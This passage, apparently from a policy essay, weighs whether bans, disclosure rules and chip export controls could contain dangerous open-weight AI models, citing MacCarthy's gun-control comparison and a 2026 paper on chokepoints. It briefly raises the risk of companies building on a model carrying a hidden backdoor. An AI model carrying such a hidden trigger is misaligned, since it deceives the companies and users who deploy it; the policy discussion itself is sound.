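A model can also be hidden inside a product. The House Homeland Security Committee's report warns that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A ban could require companies to declare which models their products are based on, with penalties for lying, and most established companies would comply. Replacing the model in some products would take them months.

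That leaves the copies on private machines. A hospital's lawyers would tell it to delete its copy, but a criminal gang would keep one, and police would find it only if they already had a reason to search the gang's computers. A gang in another country wouldn't be breaking the law.

MacCarthy replies that people make the same objection to gun control, and that governments ban guns anyway and save lives. Guns are a poor comparison because nobody can copy one in an afternoon and send it abroad. His other examples, pirated films and images of child abuse, are closer. Laws against these files haven't removed them from the internet, but have kept them off respectable websites and made them harder to find. A similar ban on a dangerous model would deter amateurs and teenagers, who might otherwise use a convenient hosted version. It would do much less to stop a skilled gang, and it would also take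 the model from law-abiding defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

How well a ban would work depends on who the dangerous users are. If the main worry is that ordinary companies will build on a model with a hidden backdoor, a ban on hosting and selling it would remove most of the risk. But if one determined group could use the model to cause a disaster, deterring everyone else isn't enough.

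Export controls have the same limits. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that they can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, because running a model of this size for many users takes a lot of them. The November rule on data centres could slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it doesn't affect the most recent one, which needs no further training to be useful.

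A government can keep weights from everybody only by acting before the developer uploads them. The United States could do that for American models, subject to the First Amendment, but it would need China's help with Chinese ones. MacCarthy thinks such help is possible on narrow dangers that both countries fear, such as biological weapons. To give Washington something to bargain with, he would require any model sold in America to pass a safety review. Chinese companies that give their weights away would lose less from being shut out of the American market than companies that sell access, but they still want American customers for their paid services.
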